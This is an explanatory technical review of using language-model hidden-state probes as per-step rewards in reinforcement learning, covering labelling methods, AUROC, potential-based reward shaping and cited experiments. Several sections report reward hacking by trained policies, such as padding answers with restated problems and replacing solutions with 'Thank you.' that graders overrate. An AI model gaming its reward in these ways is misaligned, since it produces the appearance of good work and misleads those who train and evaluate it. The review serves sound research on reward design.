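# Hidden-State Probes as Step Rewards for Language-Model Reasoning

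## Probes, reasoning steps and rewards

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while it writes to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers have long used probes to study what neural networks represent. A newer idea is to use the prediction as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A probe could grade each reasoning step during this training, not only the result. Reasoning steps seldom come with correct answers to check them against, so a grader that needs little compute would be useful. However, it would have to be accurate and stay accurate while the model trains on its grades.

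### Hidden states and steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) represents the hidden states of one token as an array of L layers by d numbers. One of the models it uses is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), for which L is 32 and d is 4,096. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a reasoning step can reflect the problem and everything the model has written since, which is why many probes read that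 one position.

The convention for where a step ends varies widely between papers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, asked for the same format where the model would follow it, but counted every sentence as a step for models with a built-in thinking mode. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, cut at blank lines and then merged neighbouring blocks until each step held at least 400 tokens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to introduce a new approach, and merged text until every chunk contained an intermediate answer that could be right or wrong.

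How a solution is divided into steps affects what a step score can mean. A 400-token step may contain both a mistake and its correction. If every sentence is a step, "Let me check that" is a step, and it is hard to say what would make it correct. Two studies that report accuracy "per step" may therefore be measuring quite different things.

### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

The reinforcement learning in question mostly uses policy-gradient methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes their common core as

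change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(rollout)

Here π(rollout) is the probability that the policy produces this rollout, and ∇ log π(rollout) is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more probable. The advantage A sets how far to move, and a negative A reverses the direction. A simple choice of A is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of its group, meaning all the rollouts sampled for the same problem. Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times, and a verifier gives 1 to the single correct attempt and 0 to the rest. The group average is 0.25, so the correct attempt gets A = +0.75 and becomes more probable, while each failure gets A = −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

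An outcome reward assigns one number to the whole rollout. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same +0.75 multiplies every token's log-probability, whether the token is good or bad. For example, suppose the problem is to find how many pencils a shop has if it has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and 8 loose ones. The correct attempt might run as follows.

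- Step 1: 12 × 15 = 170.
- Step 2: Check: 10 × 15 = 150 and 2 × 15 = 30, so 12 × 15 is 180.
- Step 3: 180 + 8 = 188.

The answer is right, so the update makes all three steps more probable, including the false multiplication. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that outcome rewards can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Conversely, an attempt that multiplies correctly but gets the addition wrong receives −0.25 on every step, including the correct multiplication. These errors tend to average out over enough rollouts, because "170" presumably appears more often in failed attempts. But that takes many samples, and Lambert notes that sparse rewards make the updates noisier.

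A step reward could give 0 to Step 1 and 1 to each of the others. It could also distinguish between attempts that end the same way, which all get the same outcome reward. But 0 may not be the right reward for Step 1. If the policy nearly always corrects the slip, the continuation value (the policy's chance of still reaching 188) has hardly fallen.

The best-known evidence for grading steps comes from a test of reward models by Lightman and colleagues. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on step labels, then had each choose among 100 sampled solutions to recent exam and competition questions. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two training sets were not comparable in this larger experiment, but step labels also gave better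 results in a smaller controlled one. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are evidence about graders rather than policies. They also cite an earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues, in which the two kinds of supervision gave similar final performance on grade-school mathematics.

### Where step labels come from

A program can compare 188 with the answer key, but it can't check Step 2 this way because a problem has many valid routes and the key lists at most one of them. Lightman and colleagues state that there is no simple way to automate supervision of steps. Formal proofs are an exception. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a language in which software checks proofs mechanically. Gadetsky and colleagues label only the position of the first error, because it may be unclear what a "correct" step is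 once the reasoning rests on a false one.

So researchers use substitutes, and the most direct is to pay people to label the steps. Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels (positive, negative or neutral) on the steps of 75,000 solutions.

A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution several times from the prefix ending at that step, and use the share of correct endings as the label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) instead counts a prefix as correct if any sampled continuation succeeds. It also finds the first error by binary search, halving the range of steps that could contain it each time, so a trace of 64 steps needs about 6 rounds of sampling instead of 64.

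The remaining substitute is a judging model, a language model instructed to mark each step. Ni and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the question, the steps and the correct final answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels 95% of the time on a sample from PRM800K and about 90% of the time on other material.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained graders on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless traces. Training on 264,000 samples with human labels gave a score of 56.5. With 860,000 samples each, labels from a judging model gave 46.5 and labels from sampled continuations gave 40.1. Continuations do badly here because a wrong step, such as "12 × 15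 = 170" in the pencil problem, counts as correct if just one of eight continuations repairs the error. When the same graders had to choose among eight complete solutions, the order reversed, but the averages all lay between 64.9% and 65.9%, a difference too small to mean much.

Subhnil and colleagues train one of their probes without separate step labels, by copying the trace's final label onto every step. This takes almost no effort, but it marks "170" as correct whenever the trace ends at 188.

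### From a hidden state to a score

The simplest probe is linear. It takes a hidden state h, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output p is the predicted probability that the label y is 1 ("correct"). Training chooses w and b to minimise the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled examples:

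loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the probe outputs 0.9 for a step, the loss is 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is incorrect, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Two precautions are common. Strong models get most intermediate answers right, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the rarer wrong answers more weight in the loss. Hidden states from the same trace resemble each other, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question. Otherwise a probe could score well in testing only because it was trained on other states from the same trace.

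Researchers who want to know what a model represents often insist on linear probes. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains that a more expressive probe might do part of the computation itself, so its success would reveal less about the hidden states. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that even a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

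Restricting probes to linear ones matters less when they serve as rewards, and several groups use slightly larger probes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put one intermediate layer between hidden state and output, p = sigmoid(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They then picked the smallest of their best-performing probes, which in many cases had no intermediate layer and was therefore linear. Guo and colleagues compute a linear score and a linear weight for every token from all layers at once, and use the weighted average to score the whole trace. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, feed the hidden states at step boundaries into a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture that language models use, to get one score per trace. Ni and colleagues also use a small transformer, but average its output within each step to score each step.

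### Process reward models

Before probes, the standard tool for grading steps was the process reward model, whose structure is much like a probe's. In Lambert's reference version, a linear layer classifies each step from the hidden state at its end, and is trained with the same kind of cross-entropy loss as a probe. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues use two linear layers instead.

Probes and process reward models differ in everything beneath the head. A process reward model has its own backbone, a complete language model that reads the finished trace as text. Training adjusts the backbone along with the head, so its hidden states become better suited to grading. A probe reads the hidden states the policy produces while generating text, and training the probe doesn't change them. Some process reward models train only part of the backbone. Gadetsky and colleagues, for example, add small trainable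 matrices to a 14-billion-parameter model and leave the original weights unchanged, but grading a trace still requires running the full model.

| Grader | Parameters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | 4,097 | each step |
| Guo and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B | about 270,000 | whole trace |
| Li and Zhu | about 2 million | whole trace |
| Ni and colleagues | under 10 million | each step |
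| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion or 72 billion | each step |

### Measuring a probe with AUROC

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the event the probe predicts occurs in only 17% of cases for one model, so a classifier that always outputs "no" would be right 83% of the time. Most studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

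Suppose a probe gives three correct steps the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect steps 0.8 and 0.3. The correct step scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect step (0.9 is higher than both incorrect scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are higher only than 0.3), so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1. Always answering "no" ties every pair, and a tie counts as half, so it gets 0.5.

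AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.67, but a policy trained on them would receive rewards half as large.

AUROC also depends on which attempts are paired, and pooling attempts from different problems can overstate how much a probe would help in training. Suppose an easy problem has three correct attempts and one wrong one, while a hard problem has one correct attempt and three wrong ones. A probe that detects only difficulty gives 0.8 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one. The AUROC across all eight attempts is 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. But the scores within each problem are equal, so every advantage is zero after subtracting the group average, and the policy would learn nothing. Li and Zhu compute AUROC within each problem and then average the results, which is more informative for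 a reward of this kind.

### The proposal

The policy already computes a hidden state for every token at every layer when it writes a trace. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications to score a step from these states. A process reward model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion multiplications for each token of the trace, because it has to read the whole text again. Li and Zhu make this saving in computation their main argument for reading hidden states. The labels are a one-off expense, and Ni and colleagues put theirs at $200, plus four GPU-hours to train the probe. If the scores are good enough, reinforcement learning could have a reward for every step with almost no extra computation.

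Hidden states already have other uses in reinforcement learning. *Right Makes Might* (2026), for instance, rewards correct rollouts for having similar hidden states at one position. Using a probe as a step reward is riskier because reinforcement learning changes the weights that produce the hidden states, in whatever direction raises the probe's score. Li and Zhu, and Ni and colleagues, did not face this problem because they kept the model that wrote the traces frozen, so their probes continued to read the kind of hidden state they had been trained on.

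## What a step score should measure and how it becomes a reward

A probe's score estimates whatever its training labels record, and the kinds of label described above record different things. Using the score as a reward therefore requires choosing which quantity the probe should estimate and how to turn a series of estimates into rewards. A poor choice can reward useless steps even when every score is accurate.

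### Three targets

A step is locally valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. For example, "12 × 15 = 170" is invalid regardless of how the trace ends. Gadetsky and colleagues train their grader on local validity, which they distinguish from the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

For traces that already contain an error, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, judge the derivation as it currently stands, which is valid if no error remains unresolved. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid derivation, and that it repairs an invalid one. If the derivation was valid with probability p before the step, its probability afterwards is

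p · (1 − break) + (1 − p) · repair

Suppose "170" has a break probability of 0.9, which lowers p from 1 to 0.1. If the following check has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, p rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. The derivation is probably valid again, even though an earlier step was invalid.

Continuation value looks ahead instead. For the prefix ending at step t it is

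V(t) = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

and it depends on which policy does the continuing. Even a valid step can lower the value by starting on a route that the policy can't finish.

Sampled continuations give only a rough estimate of V(t). With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, so labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a grader on the number of successes out of 16 instead of the ratio, and the grader predicts both the value and how reliable that prediction is. When used to choose among 16 solutions, the grader beat a standard process reward model by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the backbone. Part of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised uncertain steps.

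The remaining target is the final answer's label, copied to every step. A probe can learn a probability from this target because "170" is labeled correct in one trace and incorrect in another. These contradictions also make the target seem much cruder than the other two.

### What a probe learns from copied labels

Imagine that many traces pass through the same hidden state h, and that a share p of them end correctly. If the probe outputs f for this state, its average squared error is

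p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the error is smallest at f = p. The logistic loss is also smallest there. The best possible probe therefore outputs Pr(final answer is correct | h), even though each of its training labels was either 0 or 1.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this argument for a reward model that takes the text of the prefix as input. The model's optimal score is the continuation value, and learning it requires no extra sampling because every complete trace is already one continuation of each of its prefixes.

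A probe reads only h, so its best output is the average continuation value of all the prefixes that produce h. If two equally common prefixes have values of 0.9 and 0.5 but the same hidden state, the best output is 0.7 for both. The output equals the continuation value only if prefixes with the same h also have the same value. One layer's vector at one token may not meet this condition, because the model also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens when it continues.

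The probe must also be expressive enough to capture the relation between h and the value, which a linear probe may not be. It needs enough data to generalise from similar hidden states, because hardly any two traces share exactly the same one.

Finally, the training traces have to come from the policy whose value the probe should estimate, with the same sampling settings and no reweighting. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues give wrong answers extra weight k, which moves the optimal score from p, the chance of success, to p / (p + k(1 − p)). With k = 9, a state with a 0.9 chance of success gets a score of 0.5. This changes the size of the rewards but not the AUROC.

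### The score or the change in score

When every step has its own reward, reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, because a step can affect everything after it. So it matters whether the reward is the score itself or the change in score.

Take a trace whose continuation value is 0.5 before the first step, and suppose the probe estimates every value perfectly.

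| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Change | – | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0.4 |

If the policy now adds a filler step, such as a restatement of what it has just found, the score stays at 0.9 because the filler does no harm. The summed scores rise from 1.9 to 2.8, while the summed changes remain at 0.4. If these two traces are the only attempts at the problem, subtracting the group average from the summed scores gives the padded trace +0.45 and the shorter one −0.45, so training makes filler more probable. Averaging the scores wouldn't fix this, because the average also rises, from 0.63 to 0.70.

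Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) encountered this kind of filler in *Rewarding Progress*. In addition to the outcome reward, they gave each step a reward equal to its continuation value under a second model. Over several training runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, quoted the correct formula and answered 104,005 (the correct number is 12,650). Rewarding the change in value instead removes this incentive, because restating a problem hardly changes the chance of solving it.

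When each reward is a change in score, a step that lowers the score can still have a positive return, because the return also includes later changes. In the table, Step 2 lowers the score by 0.4, but Step 3 raises it by 0.6, so Step 2's return is −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2. Penalising Step 2 requires crediting each step with only its own change.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning had a theory of such rewards long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without altering which behaviour is best. Their answer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

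F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the present setting a state is a prefix, Φ can be the probe's score, and γ is usually 1, so F is the change in score.

The subtraction matters because a learner can otherwise collect the same bonus repeatedly. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Similarly, if a step reward counted only rises in a probe's score, the policy could earn reward repeatedly by making mistakes and correcting them.

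The shortest proof that potentials avoid this works by telescoping. For a trace that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, with γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general form:

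shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it doesn't affect how attempts rank against each other. The last potential Φ(s_N) can change the ranking because it depends on where the attempt ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state of potential 0 are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the ending with no true reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same presumably applies to rollouts that run out of tokens.

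With a verifier and a terminal potential of zero, the example trace receives +0.2, then −0.4, then 1 + (0 − 0.3) = +0.7 for a correct final step. The total is 0.5, which is the verifier's 1 minus the starting score. A wrong answer makes the total −0.5. The filler step doesn't change either total, and even a badly inaccurate probe would change them by no more than the starting score, which all rollouts in the group share. Subtracting the group average therefore gives complete rollouts the same advantages they would have without the probe.

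Ng and colleagues also prove that, conversely, an extra reward that is not a difference of potentials can make a suboptimal policy look best without further assumptions about the environment. Summed step scores are one such reward. Even when a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, enough filler steps scored at 0.9 can outweigh it.

However, the theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't address how fast training finds it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be a state's value under the best policy, because the learner could then judge each move by its immediate reward. Continuation value under the current policy is a natural approximation.

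When such a potential is used in a policy-gradient update, the rewards from any step onwards sum to the verifier's reward minus the score just before that step. For the three steps of the example, that gives 1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.7 and 1 − 0.3. The subtracted score depends only on the prefix, so it is the same for every possible next step and changes only the noise in the update, not its average. An accurate probe should reduce that noise, but an inaccurate one may increase it.

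### When there is no verifier, or the potential moves

The guarantee is useful only if there is a true reward, such as a verifier's result. Without a verifier, the total reward is the sum of the score changes, which equals the last score minus the first. If the terminal potential is set to zero, this sum is minus the first score for every attempt, so comparing whole attempts provides no training signal. If the last score is kept, the policy can increase its reward by raising that score. An attempt that goes from 0.5 to 0.99 receives 0.09 more than one that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, whether the difference comes from a better solution or more confident wording.

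Rewarding changes in score removes the incentive for padding but not for inflating the final score. On complete rollouts, a probe used this way is effectively an outcome reward, and the policy can game it like any other learned outcome reward. Crediting each step only with its own change doesn't prevent this, since inflating the final score still raises the last step's reward.

The potential may also change during training, either because researchers retrain the probe or because policy updates change the hidden states it reads. Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the earlier proofs assume a fixed potential for each state. Grześ reports that shaping also works with changing potentials under fairly mild conditions, and that his own analysis still applies, including the need for a terminal potential of zero.

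The step rewards telescope only if each prefix has the same score in both differences that use it. If a probe update changes a prefix's score from 0.7 when the policy reaches it to 0.6 when the policy moves on, the terms no longer cancel and 0.1 is left in the sum. Recording each prefix's score once and using it in both differences prevents this. That is easy if scoring happens after the rollout is complete, with one version of the probe and the reader model.

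So if a verifier supplies the true reward, probe drift need not change which policy is best, though it can still make the probe useless as a guide. Without a verifier, the last score is the objective, so a change in the probe or the hidden states changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the probability of success. Their first reason concerns search, where a program keeps only the most promising prefixes. Suppose one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. Ranking by continuation value can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because that value depends on the earlier steps as well as the new one.

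Their second point is less obvious: progress measured under the policy's own continuations adds nothing to an outcome reward. Let Q be the policy's chance of success after a step and V its chance before it, so that progress is Q − V. The outcome reward already credits the step with Q on average. Adding progress with a weight α gives

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

Since V depends only on the prefix, it drops out of the average update, leaving the original update multiplied by 1 + α.

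Setlur and colleagues therefore measure a step's progress as the change it makes in the chance that a different policy, the prover, finishes the solution correctly. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so either would give good and bad steps progress scores near zero. A useful prover has a strength somewhere in between.

One way to build a prover is to let the policy try K times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 0.1 after one possible step and 0.3 after another, a gap of 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.34 and 0.76, and the gap doubles to about 0.42. With K = 32, they are 0.97 and nearly 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. In search experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, K =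 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

The accompanying theorem gives a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover's preferences conflict with the policy's. The theorem assumes exact values for every step, but trained graders only estimate them.

Setlur and colleagues trained language models to predict progress, then used their scores alongside an outcome reward to train Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters. Accuracy ended more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The better prover for both models was the initial two-billion-parameter model, even though the policies in training soon surpassed it. However, these graders were full language models rather than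 probes. Their objective also credits each step only with its own progress, so the telescoping guarantee doesn't cover it.

A probe trained on the current policy's outcomes estimates that policy's own continuation value. Used alongside a verifier, this estimate can reduce noise but can't change the average direction of training. A probe trained before reinforcement learning and then frozen is more promising, because its labels describe the initial policy, which can serve as a weaker prover. But this works only if the probe stays accurate on the policy's hidden states as training changes them.

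### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build their rewards from the probability of making a fatal error. They call a state wrong if the trace can no longer reach the correct answer from it, and train a language model to predict e(t), the probability that step t enters such a state given that no earlier step has. The probability of having survived up to step t is then a product:

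S(t) = (1 − e(1)) · (1 − e(2)) · … · (1 − e(t))

With the log of the survival probability, Φ = log S(t), as the potential, the reward for each step is the change in Φ, which equals log(1 − e(t)), where e(t) is the step's error probability. For three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the survival probability falls to 0.9, then to 0.72, and stays there. The rewards are −0.105, −0.223 and 0. They sum to log 0.72, so each reward is that step's contribution to the log of the predicted chance of a correct answer.

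No step's reward can be positive, so adding filler never raises the total. The model may instead learn to write too few steps, because every additional step carries some risk of error. Twenty steps with an error probability of 1% each give a total reward of −0.20, while two such steps give −0.02.

Gan and colleagues object that models of this kind effectively treat everything after the first error as invalid, whereas current reasoning models often find and correct their mistakes. The survival probability can only fall, so it can't represent the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in the example trace. This is consistent if a "wrong state" means one the model can't recover from, but few states are wrong in that strict sense, because a language model can retract almost any line it has written.

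Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify their reward by the shaping theorem, but they also use the reward without a verifier. The step rewards then sum to log S at the last step, which is the grader's assessment of the finished trace. They report that training on this reward matched training on verifier rewards and resisted gaming better than earlier graders did. This is experimental evidence for their particular grader, since the theorem gives no protection when the grader supplies the only reward.

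### The lowest score instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step scores as rewards but values a trace by its lowest score instead of their sum. Every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to that lowest score, and later steps have a return of zero. The trace's value therefore stays within the range of a single score, however long the trace is.

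In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sum as usual. At their setting of T = 0.1, the worst step gets nearly all the weight. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 give a total of 0.309, close to the minimum of 0.3, and adding a filler step that scores 0.9 raises the total only to 0.310.

Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the step scores, the model's performance collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Verifier rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In a trace they analyse, the opening reasoning steps only plan the solution and score well, while the calculations contain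 errors and score badly. Summing the scores makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving the problem.

With the lowest score instead of the sum, the same model averaged 49.3 without verifier rewards, about level with the 48.3 from verifier rewards alone. Adding verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, all three runs scored between 45.3 and 46.0. The combined rewards had a clearer lead with the more general Qwen2.5-7B.

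These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, and finding it requires problems with known answers. When training continued on the grader's scores alone, the policy began to game them around step 270, and gaming occurred in every such experiment. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that the policy soon gamed a grader trained on correct labels. Their unsupervised grader held up better but didn't solve the problem.

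The lowest score is a sensible summary when the scores measure validity, as Cheng and colleagues' labels do, because a solution is arguably only as sound as its weakest step. When the scores measure continuation value, using the lowest one penalises solutions that recover from a bad step. In the example trace, Step 3 raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, but its return is zero because it comes after the low point. A probe trained on copied final labels has the same problem because it also estimates a chance of success, so the change in score suits it better.

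Neither rule stops the policy from finding text that the grader overrates. Late in Cheng and colleagues' runs, the policy replaced its solutions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the grader scored these highly. They explain that the grader scores a step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect whether a solution follows. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a step has the same limitation, unless it also reads the token that ends the model's answer.

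## How accurately probes predict correctness on recorded reasoning

Under any reward rule, the probe's scores have to carry information about correctness. The easiest way to check this is on recorded reasoning. Researchers let a model solve a set of problems, store the traces with their hidden states, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The model never trains on the scores, so these tests measure how well its hidden states predict correctness when such training hasn't changed them.

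### Intermediate answers in long traces

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another route, so one trace can contain several answers to the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict which of these answers were right. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each chunk of a trace by extracting its answer and comparing it with the known solution. Each probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. The traces came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and from five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model. Each combination of model and dataset had its own probe, trained on at most 1,000 problems.

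The table gives AUROC for the DeepSeek model based on Llama-8B. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, AIME is a harder competition for American high-school students, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
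| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes are nearly interchangeable here. Both do poorly on logic puzzles, but so does the probe trained on logic puzzles, which suggests that correctness is harder to read from hidden states on these puzzles.

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH works about as well for four of the other five models, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.90. The exception is QwQ-32B, where the GSM8K probe scored 0.74 on MATH and the MATH probe only 0.55 on GSM8K. The appendix also lists each model's gains and losses from transfer, but it repeats the same within-dataset scores for every model, apparently copied from the Llama-8B results, so the raw transfer scores are safer to use.

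Zhang, Chen and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether answers with a score of about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. They sorted the predictions into bins and averaged the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. Within a dataset the gap was mostly below 0.1, though it reached 0.14 in one case. When the Llama-8B probe moved from MATH to AIME, the gap rose from 0.03 to 0.28, while AUROC was still 0.76. So a probe can keep much of its ability to rank answers on new material and still output badly wrong probabilities, which would distort the rewards.

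Some of the results are weaker than they look. The highest AUROC on AIME, above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, comes from 104 answers to 25 problems. The Llama-8B probe was 85% accurate on AIME, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right, so always predicting "incorrect" would have been about 88% accurate. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate but labelled nearly every answer as correct.

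A further experiment tested whether the probe could predict an answer's correctness before the model had written the answer. Each paragraph in a chunk was labeled by whether the answer at the chunk's end was correct. With Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way into the chunk, 10% lower halfway and 5% lower at the 95% mark. Much of the predictive information was therefore available early, but about 77% of this model's MATH chunks end in a right answer, so always guessing "correct" might have matched or beaten the early predictions. Most chunks also continue from earlier reasoning, often checking an answer already in the trace, and the hidden state may reflect that answer or how easy the problem is.

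Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used the scores to stop the model early. Accepting the first answer with a score above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens on MATH and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with roughly 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers using a similar number of tokens. This doesn't prove that the probe distinguishes right from wrong answers within the same problem, because a probe that detected only difficulty would also stop early on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones.

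### Objections to the study

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) criticises this work in an appendix because the probe reads only the last layer, where the model has already finished the computations that determine its next token. This limits what the study can explain about how the model judges its own answers. It matters less for a reward, which only requires good predictions, though other layers might give better ones.

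Nwadike and colleagues also point to unfinished traces. The early-stopping test allowed 10,000 tokens per problem, and when they ran the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces were longer than that. The objection is only partly fair. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran their early-stopping test on MATH, with a different model. For the AUROC results they allowed 30,000 tokens, which was enough for 29 of the 30 AIME problems with the same Qwen model. But the losses were larger on KnowLogic, where only 762 of up to 1,000 training problems were kept for the smallest model. Unfinished traces probably fail more often than others, and reinforcement learning has to assign them rewards too, so a test that drops them leaves out cases the probe would have to handle.

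The last objection is that a probe might partly detect that the model remembers an answer, since MATH was public before the developers trained these models. Memorisation is less of a concern with AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had released its models, but that contest has only 30 problems.

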